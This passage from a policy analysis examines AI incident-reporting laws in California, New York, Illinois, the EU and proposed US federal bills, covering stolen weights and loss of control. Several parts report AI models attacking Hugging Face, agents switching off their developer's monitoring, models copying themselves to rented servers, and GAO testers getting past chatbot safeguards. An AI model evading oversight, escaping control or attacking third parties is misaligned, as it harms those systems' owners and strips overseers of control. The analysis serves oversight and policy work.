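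Advocates of disclosure can reply that most reasons for secrecy are temporary. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and an authority could withhold an incident report on similar terms. This works less well for stolen weights, because the thief may keep a copy for years and nobody can be sure when the danger has ended. Even then, details of how the thief got in usually stop being sensitive once the affected companies have fixed the weakness.

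The other argument for secrecy is that companies will say less if their reports are public. This is a reasonable concern in California, where the form asks for only four items and anything more is voluntary. A company that expected press coverage would have its lawyers keep the report short and guarded. But secrecy doesn't guarantee candour. A company may still hold back for fear of the Attorney General, and nobody outside government can check a confidential report against the evidence.

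US regulators of self-driving cars have faced the same problem with a similarly small group of companies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires them to report certain crashes and publishes the reports with the companies' names, but lets them ask to withhold confidential business information. Some companies have used this option to black out the description of what happened. The published data still show whose cars crashed, when and where, which is far more than California's summary will contain. In aviation's confidential reporting system, NASA removes the names and publishes the individual accounts. That protects pilots well because there are so many of them, but it would protect the few AI developers poorly.

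Outside scrutiny matters more under SB 53 because the act relies on it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Journalists can't notice that a report is missing or misleading if they can't see any reports, and an employee who suspects that the company failed to report an incident has no public file to check. LawAI sees a small benefit in this confidentiality, because it gives developers a reason to tell staff what they have reported, to avoid needless complaints to the Attorney General.

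Defenders of secrecy can argue that officials are supposed to do the checking, and that developers must already publish safety frameworks and reports on new models. But voluntary publication has been patchy. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the report behind SB 53, told CalMatters that only three of 13 companies his group had studied regularly reported incidents. The Legislature also found that mandatory reporting was necessary to give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information, which is hard to reconcile with exempting every report from disclosure.

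Cal OES could warn developers and cloud companies about a method of attack without publishing the full report or naming the victim, much as CISA issues advisories about software flaws. This would meet the most urgent need while giving up little secrecy. However, SB 53 does not require such warnings, and they would not help the public judge the developers or Cal OES.

### Use of a report in court

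A plaintiff can probably use a filed report against the company that wrote it. The exemption limits requests under the Public Records Act, which expressly preserves litigants' rights to obtain evidence. Someone injured by a stolen model could therefore sue the developer and demand its copy of the report. The plaintiff could also ask Cal OES for the report, though a court might let the agency withhold it if the need for secrecy outweighed the plaintiff's need for it.

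A report could damage the developer that files it, because the developer has to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. The report may therefore state that the developer lost control of a model and that somebody was hurt as a result. California courts generally admit a party's own statements as evidence against it. The report would not by itself prove negligence, because a careful company can also suffer a theft. New York's act expressly gives private individuals no right to sue over violations, but that does not clearly stop someone from using a report in an ordinary negligence case.

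By contrast, CIRCIA, the federal cyber-reporting law, bars litigants from obtaining a company's report to CISA or using it as evidence. It also protects documents that the company created solely to prepare the report, but not server logs, emails and other ordinary records. A similar clause in SB 53 would remove one reason for developers to write as little as possible in their reports. An injured person could still seek the underlying records, if the developer had kept them.

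## What regulators can do with a report

Cal OES must review every incident report a developer files. It may pass the report to other officials, but SB 53 does not let it demand documents, inspect a model or order a company to do anything. New York's office will have somewhat wider powers. The European Commission can even take a model off the EU market, but by early December 2026 it had publicly used only its power to ask questions.

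### Cal OES on the day after a report

In the crane example, a thief used a stolen model to injure a warehouse worker. From the developer's report, Cal OES would learn when the incident happened, why it qualifies, briefly what happened and whether it involved internal use of a model. The act's text on Counsel Stack sets no deadline for reviewing the report and doesn't say what should happen after the review.

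The office that receives the report can ask the developer which model the thief has, but SB 53 has no penalty for declining to answer. The act doesn't let the office send an inspector, make the company secure its other copies of the weights, or have a dangerous model shut down. The office can send the report to the FBI or the state Attorney General, who have investigators and can go to court.

Cal OES may have more power under other California laws. The state's Government Code lets heads of departments investigate matters within their jurisdiction and issue subpoenas, and Cal OES could argue that AI incidents came within its jurisdiction when the legislature put it in charge of the reports. A developer could answer that Cal OES is part of the Governor's office, not a department, and that a legislature that listed the office's tasks so carefully would have mentioned subpoenas if it wanted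 them. There is no public sign that Cal OES has tried to use these powers. In a catastrophe, the Governor could also declare a state of emergency and commandeer private property, possibly including a data centre in California, but one theft would hardly justify it.

Some reports may never reach Cal OES. If the office designates a federal reporting rule as equivalent to the state's, a developer can choose to comply with that rule instead, which may not require telling California. New York, by contrast, requires a developer that follows the federal rule to send the state a copy of each report when it sends the original, according to IRMI.

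### Fines in California

The Attorney General can ask a court to fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to report an incident, depending on severity. The act doesn't multiply the fine by the number of days, so a company that hides an incident for a year has probably committed one violation. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, just below what the act calls large, and 0.005% for a company with $20 billion.

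But one event can involve several violations. If the developer in the crane example hid the attack, ignored the security measures in its own framework and published a false statement about following them, it could face up to $3 million in penalties.

Smaller frontier developers must report but face no fine under SB 53. The Attorney General may be able to sue them under California's Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. The Attorney General has a reasonable case because remedies under that law generally add to those in other laws, though a small developer would object that the legislature deliberately left it out of SB 53's penalty clause. The penalties, up to $2,500 per violation, would be trivial, so such a suit would mainly be useful for getting a court order to file the missing report.

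All of these fines are for breaking the act's rules on reporting, publishing and following a framework. SB 53 has no separate penalty for losing control of a model or letting someone steal it, and no provision for ordering a repair.

### New York and Illinois from January

New York's office must also review developers' reports. According to IRMI, when deciding whether to pass a report on, the office may consider factors including the severity of the incident, continuing risks and the need to coordinate with other agencies. The office must consider sending reports to the state's Attorney General, whereas Cal OES may do so but doesn't have to. The office can also recommend changes to the act in its annual report.

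Until the office uses its power to require more information after an incident, it will have the same four items as Cal OES. New York normally gives the public 60 days to comment on a proposed rule, so a rule proposed in the first week of January could not take effect before March unless the office used the state's emergency procedure.

New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large developer that hid two incidents could therefore owe $4 million, twice California's maximum. As in California, the fines apply only to large developers. The Attorney General can also sue any business for repeated or persistent illegality under a separate, much older statute. That statute might cover a small developer that hid several incidents, but probably not one that hid a single incident.

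Illinois also can fine only large developers for unreported incidents. Its Attorney General receives each report directly, so the office can begin an investigation within a day under the state's consumer fraud law, which already gives it subpoena powers. In California, the Attorney General can't begin such an investigation until Cal OES forwards the report or the office learns of the incident some other way.

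### The EU's powers, step by step

The AI Act gives the Commission a series of powers over providers of general-purpose models, which the AI Office exercises in practice.

| Step | Legal basis | What the Commission may do | Publicly known use by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Article 91 | Require documents and answers by a deadline | Requests in August; further questions on 6 November |
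| Evaluation | Article 92 | Test the model, or appoint experts to test it | None |
| Measures | Article 93 | Request safety measures; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None |
| Interim measures | Article 5(3) of Regulation 2026/1755 | Give urgent orders before any proceedings, including keeping a model off the market | None |
| Fine | Article 101 | Fine up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

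**Requests for information.** According to Mondaq, a request under Article 91 must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and state the possible fines. It can cover the documents a provider has to keep under the act and anything else needed to show compliance. In the crane example, the AI Office could ask three questions that aren't on California's form: how many copies of the weights the company had, who could open them and what its tests showed about the model's hacking abilities.

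If a provider's answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92. It can also test a model to investigate systemic risks, without first suspecting a breach. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to request access, including to the weights, the source code and the computers that run the model, up to the level that the company's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

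These terms are much better than those METR and Redwood had at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, when they could not test the main model involved. The terms would also limit who does the work, because the Commission must consider any contracts between an outside expert and the provider over at least the previous 12 months before appointing the expert. METR's free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, might be an issue under that rule.

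An evaluation can leave much of an incident unexplained. If an intruder copied the weights with an employee's password, testing the model would show how dangerous the stolen copy is but little about the break-in. Mondaq describes a power to inspect company premises and interview people, but it applies to AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, such as a product that a company builds on its own model. The AI Office has no such power over models themselves, so it would have to learn about the break-in through documents and written questions.

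**Measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding. In the act as adopted in 2024, the clause on bringing providers into compliance covers Articles 53 and 54 but oddly omits Article 55, which contains the duties on security and incident reporting. The Commission can still fine providers for breaching Article 55.

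Securing weights would count as reducing a risk, so the Commission could ask a provider to do it after an evaluation. But a recall does not affect a stolen copy, because it only takes the product back from the provider's customers.

**Interim measures.** An evaluation followed by a request for measures could take months. Regulation 2026/1755 lets the Commission issue an order faster where there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects. The Commission needs only a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the act, and its order can keep a model off the European market. Such an order could cover an unreleased model that had escaped from a test, but it would not stop the company from using the model internally in California.

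A company might also challenge the legal basis for interim measures. The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models, as adopted in 2024, do not mention interim measures, and an implementing regulation is supposed to carry out an act without adding to its essential powers. The Commission could cite *Camera Care*, a 1980 case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, although the regulation then in force did not mention them.

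The maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million for providers with turnover below €500 million and 3% of turnover for larger ones, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The act's highest fines, which The Indian Express reported as €35 million or 7% of turnover, are for banned uses of AI and don't apply to these duties. Providers can be fined as much for ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer or refusing access for an evaluation as for failing to report.

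Before fining a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and let the provider's advisers see the file. It has five years from the end of the conduct to impose the fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), and any step it takes in the investigation interrupts that period. A company could still escape a fine by hiding a theft for long enough. If it failed to report in March 2027 and nobody found out until 2033, it would argue that the five years had passed, and the Commission would have to argue that the failure had continued until the company reported.

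### How far the Commission has gone since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers on 2 August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler's firm, which represents model providers in Europe, dealt with the requests directly, and 29 August was a Saturday.

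The AI Office sent more than 30 companies requests unrelated to incidents. It asked how they complied with copyright rules and why they had not published summaries of their training data. It asked providers of models with systemic risk about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release.

According to Mätzler, the requests were titled "Simple request for information". In other areas of EU law, a company may ignore a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. Mondaq describes the same rule for AI systems, but treats requests to model providers as binding. Treating them as binding is the better reading, because Article 101 provides for fines when a provider fails to comply with a request under Article 91.

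The Commission does not seem to have opened formal proceedings, although news reports in October described it as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one topic of its first requests for information was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. According to ECO, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon on 9 November that such requests always come first and that investigations were still possible.

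ECO's account also shows that the Commission was late to ask about the incidents themselves. Virkkunen described the first requests as being about the companies' general practices. The Commission sent questions specifically about the incidents on 6 November, 108 days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also wants to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The AI Office was still analysing the answers to its first requests when it sent the new ones.

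Uuk also describes an open letter asking EU leaders to support the Commission in using all of its powers, including fines and removal from the market. Three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote the letter, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The letter argues that the strictest duties depend on what companies say about themselves, so the EU needs to be able to check claims about, for example, computing use and test results.

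The Commission has reasons to move slowly. Lawyers dispute whether the act covers models that escape during testing, and if the Commission lost its first case on that point, every later case would be weaker. OpenAI's first notice to the Commission and the attack on Hugging Face both came in July, when the duty to report already applied but the power to fine did not. OpenAI could argue that the Commission can't fine it for anything it did before 2 August. That argument wouldn't cover failures since then, such as an incomplete follow-up report.

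Neither difficulty prevents an evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, was on sale in Europe, and the AI Office can examine a model for systemic risk without showing that its provider broke a rule. An evaluation would also give the Commission evidence that doesn't depend on OpenAI's account of its own agents. The Commission has not said publicly whether it plans one.

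### Investigations that began without a mandatory report

American authorities have investigated the 2026 incidents without receiving any report that the law required. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation by early September, according to Mission Local, and he sued OpenAI on 16 November. He relied on evidence that included OpenAI's disclosures, and on laws that predate SB 53.

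The suit asks for a court order making OpenAI change its practices, which a report to Cal OES could not produce. It also seeks civil penalties, which may be modest. If a court treated each of the roughly 80 losses of control that OpenAI has reportedly admitted as one violation of the Unfair Competition Law, the maximum would be $200,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people affected, so the total could be much higher. No court has ruled on the claims.

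An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating several AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. It normally keeps its investigations confidential until it sues or settles, so outsiders know little about how far this one has gone.

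Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI after the attack "to little avail", as Mission Local put it. Individual members cannot compel an answer to their letters, but committees can issue subpoenas, and the November elections will change who runs them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. House Democrats have not decided whether a new select panel or the existing committees would lead the investigations.

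Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, plans to examine AI risks to critical infrastructure at one of the committee's first hearings, probably early in the year, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. She also requested the audit described in that article, for which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. Its investigators got past the safeguards of each in under 12 hours and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the products. It gathered this evidence without a report from any company, but the same method can't reveal a theft of weights or a model's escape from a company's internal test, because investigators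 can test only what the public can use.

### What can still be done after a theft

A report will rarely arrive in time to stop the copying. A model with one trillion two-byte weights takes up two terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in about four and a half hours. Even the Code of Practice allows five days for a first report on stolen weights, and the state laws don't require a report until someone is hurt.

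Once model weights are public, regulators cannot get every copy deleted. After Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in 2023, the company sent legal notices asking websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing the files. A secret theft leaves regulators more room to act, because the thief may hold a single copy and have reasons not to spread it.

**Finding the copy.** Thieves often move stolen data through a rented server. American police can require the hosting company to preserve its records for 90 days while they seek a court order, and can then seize the server's contents. Since August 2026, a judge or prosecutor in one EU country has been able to order a service provider in another to produce data within 10 days, or within eight hours if lives or critical infrastructure are in danger. In extraordinary cases, the developer can also ask a US federal court to seize stolen trade secrets without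 warning the person who has them. These steps work best in the first days, before the thief moves the files again. They do little against a foreign intelligence service that has already copied the weights to its own data centre.

**Tracing the computers.** A model with a trillion weights, compressed to one byte per weight, takes up a terabyte, so holding it in memory requires at least 13 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A thief without such chips has to rent them. Many cloud customers rent that number, so searching by size alone would produce far too many suspects. Searching for the stolen files is also unreliable, because changing a single weight changes a file's digital fingerprint. The search becomes practical when investigators have another lead, such as a payment or an internet address. If the thief sells access to the model, the developer may recognise it by its answers.

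After a theft, a regulator could arrange for likely targets to be warned. The developer still has its own copy of the model, so it knows what the stolen copy can do. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can run it on widely used programs and tell their makers what it finds, so that they can repair the flaws before the thief exploits them. If the model gives dangerous help with biology, companies that make DNA to order can be warned to check their customers more carefully. Both warnings are still useful weeks after the theft. To arrange them, a regulator would have to know which model was stolen, and neither California nor New York requires a report to name it.

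After a theft, the developer can protect what is left by changing its passwords and keys and checking whether the intruder reached other models. Other developers can look for the same weakness in their own systems if someone tells them about it.

A report on a loss of control has a better chance of arriving in time, because the model may still be running. If the model is on the developer's computers, the developer can cut it off without help from an authority. If it has copied itself to a rented server, somebody has to keep paying for the server, and the host can shut it down after learning that the model is there. The hardest case is a model running on a computer it has broken into, because the owner may not know that anything is wrong. An authority with a report could at least tell the owner, although none of the four regimes requires this.

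### Who has the staff to act

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a reply that Virkkunen gave to a member of the European Parliament before the enforcement powers began (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Forty people could handle a few serious incidents a year, but the same unit would also have to check companies' safety documents and run any evaluations.

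The Commission can also call on outside experts. It appointed 60 to a Scientific Panel, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), and convened a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control. The panel's members, mostly academics serving in a personal capacity, can advise on an incident and may sometimes evaluate a model, but they are not a standing team of investigators. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser on testing, Mätzler notes. The Office has no police powers, so after a theft it would have to rely on national police to trace the thief.

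Cal OES does not appear to have said how many people work on SB 53 reports. Its cybersecurity centre already handles attacks on public bodies and companies in the state, so it should know whom to call after a theft, but judging whether an AI model is dangerous takes different skills. In the United States, the FBI is probably best placed to find stolen files, but it will learn of a Californian incident only if the developer or a state official tells it.

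Because the staff is small, it matters a lot which reports officials act on first. Ziosi lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The Carnegie report also advises the state to ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents and to improve its ability to evaluate models. One of the report's writers has joined Cal OES and so has some influence on what happens next. Another now works at Anthropic.

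California's approach depends on officials checking what companies claim, but that check is weak for incidents because Cal OES cannot make a company prove its claims. This also makes it difficult to sort reports. A four-item report on a stolen model might describe a finished episode or a thief who is planning another attack, and the official has to ask which.

Cal OES could deal first with incidents that are still going on, then with those that might also affect other developers, and leave the rest for its annual summary. It could also ask every frontier developer now for the name of an engineer who will answer the phone at night. The act doesn't require companies to name a contact, but few would want to explain a refusal after an attack.

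## Proposals to widen or replace the duties

No proposal to change these duties had become law by 4 December 2026. In California, OpenAI has asked the legislature to widen SB 53. In Congress, two House bills would require reports of stolen weights and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. One of these bills and a draft that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers would also stop states from enforcing their own reporting rules. The House bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

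### OpenAI's request to California

On 21 August, a month after admitting that its models had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's LinkedIn post. OpenAI argued that developers should have to monitor frontier models in training or evaluation for behaviour that might "bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that organisation's confidential data. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models could not get around internal controls.

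The wording closely fits the Hugging Face attack but leaves out several other events of 2026. It does not cover OpenAI's agents taking over a German wiki, because anyone could edit the wiki and so the agents compromised nothing confidential. It also does not cover agents that switch off their own developer's monitoring, because that involves no third party. It leaves out the theft of weights by a person as well.

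OpenAI asked for monitoring, and the quoted passage doesn't mention reports. A developer that found such conduct would have to report it to Cal OES only if the legislature also added it to the list of critical safety incidents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training. But the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53 mainly because it injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. Covering models in training would change little if those conditions stayed.

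Cal OES has argued that SB 53 should not make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. OpenAI's proposed wording fits that position, because it would not require a developer to report that a human hacker had stolen its payroll records. Neither Cal OES nor the two legislators most involved, Scott Wiener and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, appear to have commented on the proposal. Wiener's defence of the vetoed SB 1047 and Bauer-Kahan's doubts about compliance suggest that both see a weakness in the law, but Wiener's spokesperson did not answer Politico's questions about OpenAI's request.

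Nathan Calvin of Encode AI welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers. But he called OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny" given how the company had behaved at the time. OpenAI backed the act only after Newsom signed it. Business Insider's Pranav Dixit offered a more cynical reading, in which OpenAI advertises how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then takes credit for restraining them. The proposal is useful whatever the motive, but it would be more convincing if OpenAI had said it would do the monitoring anyway, which, according to The Next Web, it has not done.

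The request came ten days before the legislative session ended, and no legislator appears to have introduced an amendment based on it. The newly elected legislature first meets on 7 December and can also take up Newsom's November recommendations.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on 25 June, before the Hugging Face attack. He wanted the government to have "the information needed to act quickly" when a powerful system goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). A developer would have seven days to report to the Secretary of Commerce, starting when it knows or reasonably believes that one of these has occurred:

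- a model tries to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or get into systems without permission
- someone gains unauthorized access to weights, steals them or makes a credible attempt to, or a model tries to copy out weights itself
- a model shows abilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- a model shows, unprompted, that it can greatly speed up AI research, with serious implications for security
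- one of these events was likely and would have been dangerous, but something other than the developer's safeguards prevented it

None of these triggers requires an injury. The last covers near misses, but only when luck, rather than one of the developer's safeguards, prevented the incident. A company must report an attempted theft that failed because the thief lacked the skill to complete it, but the near-miss clause does not apply if the company's last working safeguard stopped him after four others had failed. Officials would surely want to know about those four failures.

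The first trigger is very wide because it has no minimum level of danger. An agent in public use might be reportable every time it worked around a blocked command, which could lead to the many trivial reports that opponents of near-miss reporting fear. The Secretary could narrow the trigger, because the bill requires regulations that avoid undue burdens. The Secretary would also decide which models are covered based on what they can do, so the rules could cover a small but dangerous model that falls below California's computing threshold.

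Several provisions would fix weaknesses in the state laws. Developers would have to report the date of discovery and any known attacker or failed safeguard, and update their reports as they learned more. The Secretary could subpoena records, which SB 53 does not let Cal OES do. If a report described an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the Secretary would have to tell congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours.

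In return, developers would get strong protection. Litigants could not use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate or prosecute the company, except for breaking the reporting duty itself. This should make companies more candid, but an attorney general who learned of a violation only from the report would have to prove it from other evidence. Agencies could still use the information to prevent harm.

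The bill has no clause overriding state law, so a developer in San Francisco could owe reports to both Commerce and Cal OES. In July, LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) listed the bill as H.R. 9477, with Moran as its only sponsor, before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July with two more members from each party. The bill, H.R. 9925 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), grew out of a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act.

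The bill keeps California's four kinds of critical safety incident but removes the injury condition from two of them. Developers would have to report any unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights, and any loss of control of the model. They would have to report within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, and tell the police within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that the June draft had allowed 15 days to report. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive them.

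The proposed trigger for theft is close to the one that California's legislators abandoned in September 2025, so the trade groups' complaints about vague wording and about copies that developers don't control would apply again. Like SB 53, the bill doesn't define loss of control. The omission seldom matters in SB 53 because few incidents meet its injury condition. Without that condition, whether an incident must be reported would often depend on what the phrase means.

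Enforcement would be much tougher than under the state laws. Smaller frontier developers could be fined too, and each day of a violation would count separately, so a company that hid a theft for a year could be fined up to $365 million, compared with $1 million in California. But the report would require nearly as little information as California's unless the Under Secretary added questions by regulation. The bill also exempts evaluators' reports from the Freedom of Information Act but has no such clause for incident reports, which could be withheld only under that law's general exemptions.

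A report of an incident could lead the Under Secretary to order a new assessment of a very large developer by a licensed outside evaluator. If the evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, sale or internal use for 45 days, and after that for renewable 90-day periods. The threshold for a suspension order is high, and *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that officials would see a lot but could act only on large events. A suspension order would also not stop a thief from running a stolen copy, because it binds only the developer and those who work with it.

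### The shutdown bill and the Senate draft

On the same day as the FRONTIER Act, Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill that would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch". Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company that ignored an order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. CISA would decide which companies, models and security incidents the bill covers.

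Roll Call's account of the bill mentions no duty to report, so the department would need another way to learn of an emergency. That would be harder if a model escaped quietly than after a public catastrophe. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI supports the bill because no current law guarantees that developers can shut their systems down. However, the FRONTIER Act would conflict with the bill by making Commerce orders the only means by which federal officials may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that section.

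In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters account based on unnamed sources. The senators had not published the text by mid-September, so people outside the talks could not tell whether it included incident reporting. A duty of care might give companies a reason to look for incidents, since ignoring warnings would be evidence of carelessness, but it would not by itself require them to report any.

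### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had privately shown lawmakers a draft bill of its own. The draft would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Department of Commerce and mirrors language in California's SB 53, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The draft's definition of an incident and its deadline for developers are not public. If it copies California's definition, it would keep the injury conditions that the FRONTIER Act drops.

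The 72-hour deadline in press accounts applies to outside evaluators, who would assess developers periodically. They would have that long to notify the Commerce Department after completing an assessment that found an "imminent enumerated risk". CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* gives the threshold for blocking a model as more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. If a model escaped the week after an assessment, an evaluator might not learn of it for months.

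To halt a model, Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other agency could act. This would protect companies from hasty or political orders, but it would also delay action in an emergency. Anthropic has reason to care about that protection, since Commerce's export controls led the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

Anthropic's draft bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", so the draft is consistent with that position only if it would be a strong law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private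 draft, and no member of Congress appears to have introduced it.

### Whether Congress should override the state laws

Congress can bar states from regulating a subject, which is called preemption. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would do this for frontier AI by barring states from adopting or enforcing any rule that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. The clause on incident reporting specifically mentions stolen weights and loss of control.

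The sponsors intended the ban on state rules to cover SB 53, though California could argue that the law is not "new" because it predates the bill. The July *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the ban's targets. The July text sets no delayed start for the ban but gives Commerce 180 days to set up its reporting channel. Until the channel opens, a developer whose model was stolen might not have to send an ordinary report to any state or federal office.

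The sponsors are now rewriting the clause. A new summary that Trahan released on 19 November proposes "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The full text is not yet public. If the federal triggers stayed as they are, California's narrower ones would be preempted, but a state could adopt a wider one, such as the risk-based definition that New York gave up. Laws that are narrower in only some respects would be harder to classify. New York's trigger is narrower than the FRONTIER Act's, but its office can demand more information after an incident, as the federal Under Secretary could.

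The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) defends preemption as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, made the same case on 1 December, arguing that inconsistent rules cost smaller businesses most. His association estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it gives almost no indication of what incident reports cost.

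The patchwork argument is currently weak for incident reporting, because the three states define a critical safety incident in the same words. The short reports they require differ mainly in when they are due and where they are sent. The argument would become stronger if many more states passed laws with their own definitions, which could happen soon. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill that would require AI companies to report incidents, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress after Democrats won full control of six more state governments.

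Critics of preemption worry about what would replace the state laws, and for how long. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) supports the safety provisions of the June draft but judges it harmful overall because it would preempt state laws so broadly. The draft would have restricted state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia told the December panel. He would still leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and these arguably include the theft of a frontier model. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts.

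OpenAI instead favours what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that eventually become the national standard, though Calvin thought this sounded like ordinary federalism.

The Trump administration has tried to restrict state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal law can implicitly override some of them. Butler's group argues that neither the president nor the commission has that power. No court has ruled on the question, and the state reporting duties remain in place.

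Any federal law will need the agreement of a Democratic Congress and a Republican president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for rules on frontier models but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

### How SB 53 can accept a federal rule

SB 53 already provides a way to avoid duplicate reports without preemption. The text on Counsel Stack sets out the procedure:

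1. Cal OES may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. It doesn't have to.
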